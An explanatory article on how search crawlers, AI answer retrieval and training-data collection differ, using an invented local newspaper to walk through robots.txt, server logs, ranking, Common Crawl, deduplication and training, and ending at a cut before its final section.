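# Search crawling, retrieval for AI answers and training-data collection: how they differ

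## What a crawler does with a web page

A web crawler is a program that requests web pages automatically, following links or working through a list of addresses. Search engines, which have used crawlers since the early years of the web, copy pages, build an index from the copies and show people links to the originals. Companies that make AI models now copy pages for two further purposes. In training-data collection, a developer gathers text in bulk and uses it to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). In retrieval for AI answers, a system looks up or fetches pages so that a model can use their text while it answers a question.

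All this copying looks much the same to a website's operator. The differences emerge afterwards, in what the copier keeps, whether the site can withdraw it, what the site gets in return and how the law treats the copying. A good deal therefore depends on the little information that the crawler and website exchange before the server sends the page.

### The request and the log

In an invented example, a local newspaper called the Ostermere Gazette publishes an article on the night of 11 November 2026 reporting that the river has burst its banks, 40 houses are under water and the Mill Street bridge is shut. The next afternoon the editors correct the figure to 60 houses. The article is free to read, and its address is the newspaper's host name followed by the path /news/river-flood.

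To get the article, a program first looks up the host name to find the IP address of the newspaper's server, the number other machines use to reach it. It then opens a connection and sends a request, which is a short text message. The first line contains a method (nearly always GET, for retrieving something) and the path. Header lines follow, including User-Agent, which normally contains the crawler's name. The server replies with a status code, its own headers and, if the request succeeds, the page. A crawler then stores the page, picks out the links and adds them to its queue.

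The standard for these exchanges is *HTTP Semantics*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. *HTTP Semantics* defines a "user agent" as any program that starts a request, including browsers, crawlers and the software in light bulbs. It has no field for stating the request's purpose.

Most servers write one line to a log for each request. Two lines for the flood article might look like this, with the User-Agent text shortened:

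```
192.0.2.17 - - [12/Nov/2026:06:14:09 +0000] "GET /news/river-flood HTTP/1.1" 200 48210 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 ... OAI-SearchBot/1.4"
198.51.100.8 - - [12/Nov/2026:06:52:40 +0000] "GET /news/river-flood HTTP/1.1" 200 48210 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 ... GPTBot/1.4"
```

NXLog's *Parse events in Common and Combined Log Format* describes each field in this common layout. The fields, from left to right, are the sender's IP address, two for the identity of a logged-in user (empty on a public page), the time, the request, the status code (200 means success), the size of the reply in bytes, the page the visitor came from, and the User-Agent text.

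The next-to-last field is empty in both lines because no one clicked a link. When a person follows a link from ChatGPT, the browser's request often lists ChatGPT as the referring site. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, used this to distinguish people from programs in the logs of Glasp, the site of YouTube summaries where they work. They identified assistants' fetches by names such as ChatGPT-User, and people's visits by ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity appearing as the referring site or as a tag in the address.

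Both programs in the Gazette's log belong to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search features, and GPTBot collects pages that may go into training. The names therefore give a hint about how a page will be used, but the server sent both programs the same 48,210 bytes, and neither log line determines what happens to them next. OpenAI states that if a site allows both programs, it may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the article could end up in the training data even if the log had no GPTBot line.

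A crawler's name also does not prove who sent the request. Anyone can type "GPTBot" into a User-Agent header, as the marketing news site PPC Land points out, so careful site owners compare the sender's IP address with the ranges that the company publishes. OpenAI's list for GPTBot held 21 ranges in August 2026. Google also lets site owners check its crawlers with a reverse lookup, which turns the IP address back into a host name. These checks establish who sent the request, but site owners still have to rely on the company's description of its crawlers to learn the request's purpose.

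### Access and use

Permission to crawl covers both access, which is whether a program may fetch a page, and use, which is what the program's operator may do with the copy afterwards. A website can control access on its own because its server can refuse to send the page, but it has no such control over use because the copy is by then on someone else's machines.

Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, tries to extend technical control as far as possible and runs into this limit. The paper proposes that crawlers attach a cryptographically signed statement of purpose to each request. The signature would prove who made the statement, but not that it was true. Chowdhury leaves it to contracts to govern what a developer does with text it has lawfully received, including training.

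Breaches of rules about using a page are also harder to detect than breaches of rules about fetching it. If the Gazette bars a crawler from the flood article and the crawler fetches it anyway, the editors can find the request in their log. But they can't tell from the log whether a company that promised to use its copy only for search later trained a model on it.

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group was still working on in August 2026, would make the distinction part of web standards. It has separate rules for "acquisition" and "usage", and the usage rules cover only pages that a crawler may fetch. Under the draft, a crawler follows the preferences in force when it fetches a page, and later changes do not apply to copies it already has. If the Gazette adds an objection to training on 13 November, for example,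 the objection does not cover copies fetched the day before. It takes effect only once the crawler has read the new preferences and fetched the article again.

### robots.txt

The main tool sites have now, robots.txt, is older and deals with access. Martijn Koster, who ran a website, came up with it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted it, and for over 20 years it worked by custom. In 2022, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, turned the custom into a proposed IETF standard, RFC 9309.

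The file is plain text at the top level of a site, where anyone can read it. Suppose the Gazette publishes these four lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /news/
Allow: /news/weather/
User-agent: *
```

A User-agent line opens a group, and the rules beneath it apply to the crawler it names. The first group is for GPTBot. The second, marked with an asterisk, is the wildcard group, for every crawler without a group of its own. GPTBot has to compare each page's path with the rules in its group, starting from the first character. The flood article at /news/river-flood matches only the Disallow line, so GPTBot should not fetch it. A tide table at /news/weather/tides matches both the 6-character Disallow rule and the 14-character Allow rule. The longer rule applies, so GPTBot may fetch the page. If the matching rules were the same length, the Allow rule would apply. GPTBot may also fetch any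 page that matches no rule, such as the sports results. OAI-SearchBot has no group of its own, so it uses the wildcard group, which contains no rules, and may fetch everything.

A crawler with its own group ignores the wildcard group entirely. If the editors later add "Disallow: /drafts/" at the bottom of the file to keep all crawlers out of the drafts, GPTBot can still fetch them.

Chowdhury objects that robots.txt cannot distinguish training from indexing or from a live request for an answer. This is true of the format, which lets a site specify crawler names and paths but not purposes. Some companies get around this by giving each purpose its own crawler name. OpenAI, for example, treats a rule blocking GPTBot as a sign that the site's content should not be used for training. But this depends on the company. If a company uses the copies from one crawler for several purposes, a site has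 to allow all of them or none, unless the company provides another way to choose.

Many sites do not set different rules for AI training crawlers and AI search crawlers, even where they could. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the crawling rules of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026. Of these, 467 had no rule naming an AI crawler, and only 15 blocked a training crawler while allowing the AI search crawlers. Startups want to be found and have little text worth protecting, so these figures are a poor guide to what newspapers do.

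### Asking and refusing

Koster and colleagues write in the robots.txt standard that its rules "are not a form of access authorization," so the file does not stop a crawler that ignores it. Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* gives the same warning and recommends a password for anything private. It adds that Google may still list the address of a blocked page, without a description, if other sites link to it.

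A server or firewall can refuse a request without the crawler's cooperation. It checks the request by crawler name, IP address or behaviour, and can return status code 403 (forbidden) or 401 (login required) instead of the page. However, it can stop only the programs it recognises.

A site can use both robots.txt and a bot-blocking service, and the two can contradict each other. OpenAI tells advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check robots.txt first and then any bot-blocking service, since a crawler has to get past both. Under RFC 9309, a crawler that gets an error code in the 400s when it requests robots.txt may treat the whole site as open, so a firewall that rejects the request with such a code formally leaves the site unrestricted. If the code is in the 500s, which indicates a server fault, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed. Mehri and colleagues got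 errors in the 400s at seven of the 600 sites they tried. The errors may well have come from firewalls, but the standard required the researchers to count the sites as unrestricted.

### Three purposes for one page

How a crawled page is used depends on the crawler's purpose. In retrieval for AI answers, the page's text goes into the model's context window, which is the text the model can process while producing one answer.

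| | Search crawling | Retrieval for AI answers | Training-data collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the fetch | A schedule, and links the crawler finds | A person's question, or a schedule if the company builds an index in advance | A bulk crawl |
| What the operator stores | A copy and an index entry | Text in the context window, often an index entry too | A copy in a dataset, from which training adjusts the model's parameters |
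| For how long | Until the engine updates or drops the entry | One answer; longer for an index | As long as someone keeps the dataset or the model |
| What the reader sees | A link with a title and a short extract | A written answer, often with links | A model's output, normally without a link |
| What the site gets back | Visits from people who click | Some visits, if people follow the links | No visits |

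A search engine can replace 40 houses with 60, the Gazette's corrected figure, after its crawler next visits the page. An assistant that fetches the article on the evening of 12 November will find 60, but one that relies on an index from that morning may still answer 40. A training dataset compiled that morning will contain the old figure until someone collects the page again, and correcting the dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

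Mehri and colleagues treat building an index for AI answers and fetching a page at a person's request as two separate roles. The table combines them because both give the page's text to a model, but they can involve quite different pages. In the Glasp logs, Watanabe and Nakayashiki found that 57.8 percent of the pages ChatGPT-User fetched had received no visits from Googlebot or Bingbot in the previous three to four weeks. Google and Bing may still have had those pages in their search indexes from earlier visits.

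### Crawler, scraper, agent, fetcher

People use several words for these programs, and the choice often carries a judgement. "Crawler" is the neutral technical term. "Scraper" tends to be an accusation, and PPC Land uses it for a program that gives a false name. *Best Practices for Responsible Web Data Collection* (Badii, Levy and McKenna, 2026) calls automated copying "web data collection", which sounds far more respectable. "Agent" suggests someone acting on another's behalf. Chowdhury uses it both for programs that work for an answer service and for programs that work for one person and can use that person's subscriptions. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, lists GPTBot as an "AI Crawler" and OAI-SearchBot as "AI Search" in its *Bot reference*, although both crawl.

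Whether a program is called a crawler or a fetcher has practical consequences. *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026) defines a crawler as a program that retrieves pages without a human starting each request. That definition excludes programs such as ChatGPT-User, which request a page because a person's question led to it. Google calls its own programs of this kind user-triggered fetchers and says that they generally ignore robots.txt because a user asked for the page. OpenAI gives the same reason for saying that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. If the Gazette's editors bar every crawler in robots.txt, they may still find ChatGPT-User in their log.

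## Googlebot and ordinary web search

Googlebot, which collects pages for Google Search, is the usual example of a search crawler. The name once covered all of Google's crawling. According to Google (2026), Googlebot is now one of dozens of clients of a shared crawling platform, which Google Shopping, the advertising service AdSense and others use under their own names. A Googlebot entry in the Ostermere Gazette's log therefore means that the request came from Google Search, which now offers AI-written answers as well as links.

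### From address to index

There is no central register of web pages, so Google has to find them. Google says in its guide to Search that it does this by following links and reading sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners can submit.

How soon Googlebot fetches the flood article depends on how much crawling the Gazette's server can handle and how much Google wants the pages. According to Google's *Optimize your crawl budget*, every site starts with the same cautious crawl limit, which Google raises while the server responds quickly and lowers if it slows down or returns errors. Google's demand for a page depends partly on the page's popularity and the need to pick up changes, so a front page that changes every hour will normally get far more visits than a council report from 2019.

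Googlebot fetches at most the first 2 MB of a web page. The flood article is about a fortieth of that size. Google then usually renders the page, running its JavaScript much as a browser would, because many sites use scripts to load their text.

Next, Google looks for duplicates. If a regional news site has republished the flood report, Google groups the two pages and picks the more representative one as the "canonical", the version it normally shows. It may not pick the Gazette's. Google warns that it may not crawl, index or show a page, even if the page follows all of Google's guidelines.

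### A three-page index

A crawler's copies are pages with words in them. An inverted index reverses this and lists, for each word, the pages that contain it, so that the search engine does not have to read every page for every search. Suppose the Gazette had only three pages, each consisting of a headline:

- Page A: River floods 40 houses, Mill Street bridge shut
- Page B: Mill Street bridge repairs start Monday
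- Page C: Rowing club cancels river race

Part of the index would look like this, with the number showing the word's position on the page:

| Word | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| bridge | A7, B3 |
| houses | A4 |
| mill | A5, B1 |
| race | C5 |
| river | A1, C4 |

When someone searches for "river bridge", the engine looks up two rows. Only page A is in both. An engine that also accepts partial matches has to put all three pages in order, and a long-established formula for this is Okapi BM25. With customary settings, it adds up the following for each word in the search:

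```
rarity × 2.2f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L/M))

rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))
```

f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, L is the page's length in words, and M is the average length. N is the number of pages in the index, and n is the number that contain the word. "River" and "bridge" each occur on two of the three pages, so both have a rarity of ln 1.6, or 0.47. Page A scores 0.85, page C 0.51 and page B 0.48. Page C scores higher than page B only because it is shorter. Repetition has a limited benefit because the part of the formula after the rarity stays below 2.2, however often the Gazette writes "river".

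The reader then sees a title, a short extract (the "snippet") and an address for each result. To read the article, the reader has to click the link, which loads the page from the Gazette's server.

### Machine learning in the ranking

Google's traditional ranking was in the style of BM25, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the Google Search antitrust case. The notes also mention more than 100 other signals, or measures that affect a page's position. One signal, Navboost, records how often people clicked on a page after a given search over the past 13 months. Another, PageRank, is one of Google's original signals and relates to a page's distance from a known good source, according to another Department of Justice exhibit.

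Google later added signals from machine-learning models, including RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed. RankEmbed converts the search and the page into two lists of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It then multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results to get a score. In a simplified example with two numbers per list, a search might become (2, 1), the flood article (3, 1) and the rowing report (1, 2). The article scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and the rowing report 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. A search for "Ostermere crossing closed" can find the article this way even though it says that a bridge is shut. The method is very fast, but Nayak said it can do poorly on unusual searches.

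Training such a model requires examples of searches and pages, and the pages come from the crawl. Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from one month of search data. The search consultant Marie Haynes, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, says a version called RankEmbed BERT was trained on 70 days of search logs plus scores from human raters. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its ruling on remedies in the antitrust case, quoted testimony from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company had used AI in its main products, including Search, for "well over a decade".

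A site that has allowed crawling "for search" has therefore long allowed some machine learning too. A ranking model differs from a chatbot in its output, which is a score that helps decide the order of the links. But the same technology can serve both. Google uses FastSearch, a quick search system based on RankEmbed, to find pages for answers in its Gemini app.

### What a site can still withdraw

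Once Googlebot has copied a page, the site can still influence what Google shows. It does this with rules in the page's code or in the headers that the server sends with the page. Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025) traces how these rules grew from a handful, including noindex and nofollow, to a longer list that covers extracts as well. The Gazette might put this line in the code of the flood article:

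```
<meta name="robots" content="max-snippet:60, unavailable_after: 2026-12-31">
```

According to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, the first rule limits the extract to 60 characters, and the second takes the page out of the results after the end of the year. A nosnippet rule would remove the text extract. The editors could also use data-nosnippet to keep just one passage, such as a paragraph naming the flooded families, out of the extract. If two rules conflict, Google applies the more restrictive one. The nosnippet and max-snippet rules also limit what Google's AI Overviews can use as direct input.

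To remove the article from the results entirely, the editors can add noindex, or delete the page so that the server returns status code 404 (not found). Google has to visit the page again to detect either change, unless the editors use its separate removal procedure. A common mistake is to both add noindex and block the page in robots.txt. Googlebot then obeys the block and doesn't fetch the page, so it never reads the noindex rule.

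Removal works because a search engine consults its index for every search. In the three-page example, Google would delete A7 from the row for "bridge", A1 from the row for "river" and so on. After that, no search could return page A, and the other two pages would be unaffected. Deleting those entries does not retrain a ranking model that was already trained on the page, but the model can only score pages that are still in the index, so page A would not appear in the results.

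### Copies in return for visits

Crawling uses a site's server capacity, and search engines sell advertising next to results built from other people's pages. In return, sites get visitors, whom they can show advertisements or persuade to subscribe. Publishers and search companies often describe this as a bargain, although hardly anyone negotiated it and sites take part unless they opt out. Google doesn't promise to show a page or send it visitors, and it says it doesn't accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher.

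Site owners do, however, behave as though they were trading. *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*, a reposted filing from the antitrust case, cites testimony by Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft that sites give large search engines more freedom to crawl because they send more traffic. Sites often bar small engines, whose crawling costs them more than the resulting traffic brings in. Microsoft competes with Google and had an interest in stressing the advantages of size, but the reasoning is plausible. It also implies that site owners are least able to refuse the largest engine, because they would lose the most traffic.

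Publishers began to dispute the terms early on. In March 2005 the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) sued Google for showing its headlines, photographs and opening lines in Google News. AFP earned its money by selling reports to newspapers and websites, so it gained little when Google's links sent readers to those customers. The two companies settled in 2007 with a licensing deal.

In 2007 a group of publishers' associations released the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP), an extension of robots.txt meant to let any site state, for instance, how long a search engine could keep a copy of a page or how much of it to display. The major search engines never adopted it, so it had no effect. In 2019 Google introduced its own rule, max-snippet, which lets publishers limit the length of extracts.

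Rupert Murdoch, chairman of News Corporation, threatened in November 2009 to take the company's newspapers out of Google when they began charging readers online. Google replied that any publisher could already do so with robots.txt. When *The Times* of London introduced its paywall in 2010, it kept its articles out of search results, but two years later it let Google show their opening lines again.

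A Spanish law passed in 2014 required news aggregators to pay for extracts and did not let publishers waive the fee, even to attract visitors. Google closed Google News in Spain that December, shortly before the law took effect, but kept its ordinary search engine open. Google News returned in 2022, after Spain had changed the law to let publishers make their own deals.

These disputes suggest that Google and publishers were following a custom rather than an agreement. A publisher could leave the index and Google could close a service, and neither owed the other a fixed number of visits or a fixed price.

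### Three court decisions in the United States

The custom could survive without an agreement partly because American courts found that search engines did not need permission for the copying at issue. The courts relied mainly on fair use, a rule of US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A use with a new purpose or character is called "transformative", which counts strongly in the copier's favour.

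The leading decision is *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In January 1999 the crawler of an image search engine, Arriba, copied 35 pictures by Leslie Kelly, a photographer of the American West, made small, low-resolution thumbnails from them and deleted the full-size copies. Kelly argued that an exact copy could not be transformative. The court disagreed because Arriba used the thumbnails to help people find things, while Kelly had made the pictures as art. It also found that the thumbnails did not harm Kelly's market, since anyone who wanted a good-quality picture would still have to visit a site that had it. The court left open whether Arriba could display the full-size pictures on its own pages.

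Cached pages raised a harder legal question because they could be as readable as the originals. Google used to offer a "Cached" link beside many results that opened its stored copy of the whole page. Blake Field, a lawyer and author, wrote 51 works in three days, put them on a website whose robots.txt invited all crawlers, and sued Google for $2.55 million over the cached copies. In *Field v. Google Inc* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada ruled for Google on several grounds, including fair use. The court considered the use fair because the copies were useful when the original page was unavailable or had changed, they linked prominently to the original, and there was no evidence that people had read them instead of visiting Field's site.

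The court also held that Field had given Google an implied licence, because he knew that a noarchive tag would stop the cached links, knew that Google would treat its absence as permission, and deliberately left it out. This is the closest the three decisions come to treating the exchange as an agreement, but it depended on what Field knew, and a site owner who had never heard of the tag would be in a different position. Field challenged only Google's delivery of the stored copies to readers, not Googlebot's original copying of the pages.

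Perfect 10, the claimant in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (9th Cir. 2007), sold photographs of nude models to subscribers. Other websites had posted some of them without permission, and Google's image search showed thumbnails of those copies. Unlike Kelly, Perfect 10 also sold small versions of its pictures for mobile phones, and a lower court had ordered Google to stop showing the thumbnails partly for that reason. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. It found Google likely to win on fair use because nobody had shown that people were downloading the thumbnails to their phones, and because the search engine had turned each picture into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information."

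In this case the thumbnail linked to an unauthorised copy on someone else's website, so Perfect 10 did not get the visit. The court still considered the use highly transformative because, whether or not the photographer gained visitors, the thumbnail served a different purpose from the photograph and had not been shown to replace it.

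## Common Crawl and the collection of training data

Common Crawl is a US non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download the copies for free. It doesn't have a search engine that could send readers to those pages, and it doesn't sell a chatbot. But AI developers have used its archive to train models for years, so a newspaper's text can end up in a model's training data even if the developer never crawled the newspaper's site.

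Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl, which has operated since 2007, and the Elbaz family trust paid almost all of its costs for about 15 years. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave $250,000 each, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The executive director, Rich Skrenta, says that such donations cover a small fraction of the budget and that donors have no control over what Common Crawl collects or removes.

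### What CCBot collects

The organisation's crawler, CCBot, works through a list of candidate addresses sorted by host, waits a few seconds between requests to the same site, and slows down if the server returns errors, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It obeys robots.txt, including the Crawl-delay line, which a site can use to request longer pauses. Some other programs falsely call themselves CCBot, so Common Crawl's *CCBot* page recommends checking the sender's IP address with a reverse lookup, as Google does for its own crawlers.

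CCBot normally fetches only a random sample of a site's pages, so it might never fetch the Ostermere Gazette's flood article. Suppose it does so on the morning of 12 November, when the article still gives the figure of 40 houses. The Gazette's robots.txt bars GPTBot, but not CCBot, from the news pages.

The article then becomes part of that month's release. The October 2026 release contained 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that CCBot collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks in August. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. The pages took up 360 TiB uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), or roughly 185 kilobytes each.

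Each release comes in three main forms. WARC files hold the full exchange with the server, including the request, the reply's headers and the page's code. WAT files hold information about the pages, such as their links, and WET files hold plain text. The compressed WARC files for August took up 84.78 TiB and the WET files 5.84 TiB, since most of a modern web page is not readable text.

For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were mainly researchers, who used the data for purposes such as improving translation software and tracking the spread of disease. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 in 2020. Developers have derived more than 50 training datasets from it, including Google's C4, which together have been downloaded tens of millions of times. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), whose developers processed Common Crawl data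 up to October 2025.

### From the archive to a dataset

Raw crawl data makes poor training material because so much of it is menus, spam and repetition. Developers clean it first, and a few of them publish their method. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the text used in the model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, came from Common Crawl. Its developers started with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents, counting a page once for each time CCBot collected it.

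The first step is to extract the article from the page's code. Common Crawl's WET files already contain plain text, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on another cleaning method, notes that most large projects do their own extraction because it gives them more control over what they keep. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports using Trafilatura, a program that strips out menus and other standard text. Trafilatura could easily remove a copyright notice at the foot of the Gazette's page too.

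Developers then filter the documents. The Olmo developers discarded documents with a lot of internal repetition or common spam phrases, then used a small language classifier to keep only English text. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* team kept English and Chinese, blocked known malicious sites and ran a classifier for sensitive content. The flood article would probably pass all of these filters.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) reports how much text remained after each step in building a dataset from 96 Common Crawl releases. Extraction and the first filters left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each release reduced this to 20 trillion, and further quality filters reduced it to 15 trillion. For a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, the team had a language model rate a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings, which kept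 1.3 trillion tokens. A page can therefore be in the Common Crawl archive without being used to train a particular model. For example, FineWeb-Edu would probably not include a report on a local flood.

### Two versions of one article

Deduplication, the removal of duplicates, can determine which version of the article a model learns from. Suppose that CCBot returns in December and copies the corrected article, with 60 houses. The two versions are not identical, so a search for exact copies misses them. Developers also measure how much two documents overlap, often with the Jaccard similarity. This is the number of short word sequences that both documents contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains.

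If the sequences are pairs of adjacent words, the headline "River floods 40 houses, Mill Street bridge shut" has seven pairs. Changing 40 to 60 replaces two of them, so the two versions share five of nine distinct pairs, a similarity of 0.56. In a 600-word article in which no pair repeats, the same correction would leave 597 of 601 pairs shared, a similarity of 0.99.

Comparing billions of documents this way would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each word sequence into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short list of numbers that the program can compare quickly. The FineWeb team used 112 functions in 14 groups of eight and treated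 two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of that is

```
1 − (1 − s^8)^14
```

which is 77 percent at a similarity of 0.75 and practically 100 percent at 0.99. (FineWeb used sequences of five words, but the two flood articles would still score about 0.98.)

The Olmo developers kept the most recent copy in each group of near-duplicates, which would favour the 60-house version. Both versions could still remain, because the developers split the collection into 32 parts and looked for near-duplicates only within each part. The FineWeb team deduplicated each release separately, which would leave both versions in the data. They had also tried deduplicating across releases, but this left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them did little better than models trained without any deduplication.

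If a regional news site republished the Gazette's report and CCBot visited that site later, the Olmo method would keep the regional site's copy instead of the Gazette's. The report would then remain in the dataset under the regional site's address even if the Gazette barred CCBot completely.

### What training does to the text

Before training, a program called a tokenizer converts the text into tokens. Common words usually become one token each, while a rare name such as Ostermere might become three. The model then predicts each next token in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token a little more likely.

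A model with only two parameters shows the principle. Suppose the text so far is "River floods 40" and the next word can be either "houses" or "cars". The parameters are the scores for these two words. Both start at 0, so each word has a probability of 50 percent. In the article, the next word is "houses". A standard training rule subtracts that word's probability from 1, multiplies the result by a fixed step size, here 0.1, and adds the product to the word's score. The score for "houses" rises by 0.05, the score for "cars" falls by 0.05, and the probability of "houses" becomes 52.5 percent.

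If the regional site's copy comes next, the same rule raises the score for "houses" by 0.0475, slightly less than the first time because the prediction has already improved. The score is now 0.0975, and the probability is 54.9 percent. The score does not record which part of it came from the Gazette and which from the regional site.

Subtracting the Gazette's contribution afterwards doesn't quite work either. Taking 0.05 away from 0.0975 leaves 0.0475, but a model that had seen only the regional copy would have a score of 0.05. The difference is tiny here, but in a real model each article affects many of the billions of parameters, which every other text affects too, and each later change depends on all the earlier ones. The only sure way to undo an article's influence is to train the model again without it, either from the start or from a version saved before the article was used. Researchers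 are working on approximate methods that need less computation, called machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that nothing of the text remains. By comparison, Google can remove a page from its search index by deleting the page's entries.

Developers can also add a filter that stops a model from outputting certain passages. The filter changes what users see but not the model's parameters.

### Memorised passages

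The parameters do not normally contain a readable copy of the article, but a model can learn some passages so well that it reproduces them word for word. Repetition in the training data makes this more likely, which is one reason developers remove duplicates. The Olmo developers also marked any stretch of text of 500 or more bytes that occurred more than once.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely models are to reproduce passages from books word for word. They studied models whose parameters anyone can download, which let them calculate the probability of a particular output instead of prompting the model thousands of times. They cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly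 the next 50.

Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had at least an even chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. This is a demanding test, since the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 percent on average. The largest models had not memorised most of the books.

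Harry Potter is probably a poor guide to whether a model could reproduce the flood article, because people have copied and quoted it all over the internet. A model is much less likely to repeat word for word a local report that appears once or twice, although it could repeat a news agency story that hundreds of sites republish. A failed attempt to extract an article doesn't prove that the model never trained on it. The model may have learned that Mill Street has a bridge without being able to repeat the sentence that mentioned it.

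### After a site opts out

If the Gazette's editors decide to opt out on 20 November, they can block CCBot in robots.txt. Once CCBot has read the new file, it will stop fetching the Gazette's pages. The copy from 12 November stays in the archive and in any datasets made from it, and someone could use that November release to train a new model in 2028. The editors would have no way of knowing, because developers download the archive from Amazon's storage service and the Gazette's own log has only one line for CCBot's visit.

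Common Crawl's releases include the robots.txt files that CCBot read, so a careful developer could see that the Gazette had barred GPTBot from its news pages and drop the article. Other developers may see no reason to apply a rule addressed to OpenAI's crawler.

In a submission to a UK government consultation on copyright and AI, Common Crawl argued that training opt-outs should bind whoever trains a model and not the organisations that build archives. There is a good case for this, because the archive holds over 250 billion pages and many of its users are not training chatbots. If opt-outs bound the archive too, a linguist would lose material because a publisher objected to chatbot training. But Common Crawl's proposal would leave the Gazette relying on developers it cannot identify to honour its opt-out. Stefan Baack, a former researcher at Mozilla, suggested that Common Crawl require attribution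 from anyone who uses its data, which would at least help publishers trace their work. Skrenta rejected the idea, telling *The Atlantic*, "We can't police that whole thing."

Common Crawl also tells site owners that they can benefit from being in its archive. It argues in blog posts that businesses need to be in training data if they want AI assistants to know about them, and in 2026 it published a free guide to staying visible in its crawl. This argument may well appeal to a company that wants chatbots to recommend its products, but it is less attractive to a newspaper, whose product is the text itself.

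### The dispute over paywalled articles

On 4 November 2025 *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who had found millions of articles from publications such as *The Economist*, *The New York Times* and *The Atlantic* itself in Common Crawl's archive. Readers normally have to pay for many of them. According to PPC Land, many news sites send the full article to every visitor, along with code that hides the text from anyone without a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never runs that code, so it stores the whole article.

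Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied the same day that CCBot does not go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. Sebastian (2022), writing for the project in the mailing-list message *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*, had already listed "no execution of Javascript" among its precautions, along with no cookies and no false names. The two accounts can be reconciled because CCBot could collect paid articles without doing anything special to get past the paywalls. The publishers' servers sent the full text, and CCBot did not run the scripts meant to hide it. A publisher can prevent this by checking for a subscription before its server sends the text.

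The evidence on deletion is less favourable to Common Crawl. *The New York Times* asked the organisation to remove its articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers, made a similar request a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish group that about 50 percent of its members' content "has been removed". Reisner found large quantities of both groups' articles still in the archive, and saw no sign in the file dates that anyone had changed the files' contents since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website nevertheless showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, and gave similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had concluded from the tool that its articles were gone.

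Skrenta answered that the organisation cannot edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to the old pages through its public search tools and indexes. Skrenta wrote that a "no captures" result reflects how those indexes work and was never meant as legal confirmation of removal. His account of the technology is reasonable, but he concedes Reisner's main point, that the text was still in files developers could download. He also doesn't explain what the lawyer's 50 percent referred to. Replacing every affected file would not remove the copies that others had already made.

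In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a list of everyone who had sent it a legal request to opt out. According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), the list includes the BBC, *The Guardian* and Reuters, and a single entry from a US trade association covers more than 900 news websites. In 2026 the lawyer for Digital Content Next, another US publishers' association, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting protected content from the association's members and delete what it already had. Whether training on such articles is fair use is a separate question, which is at issue in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI.

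### Who withholds pages

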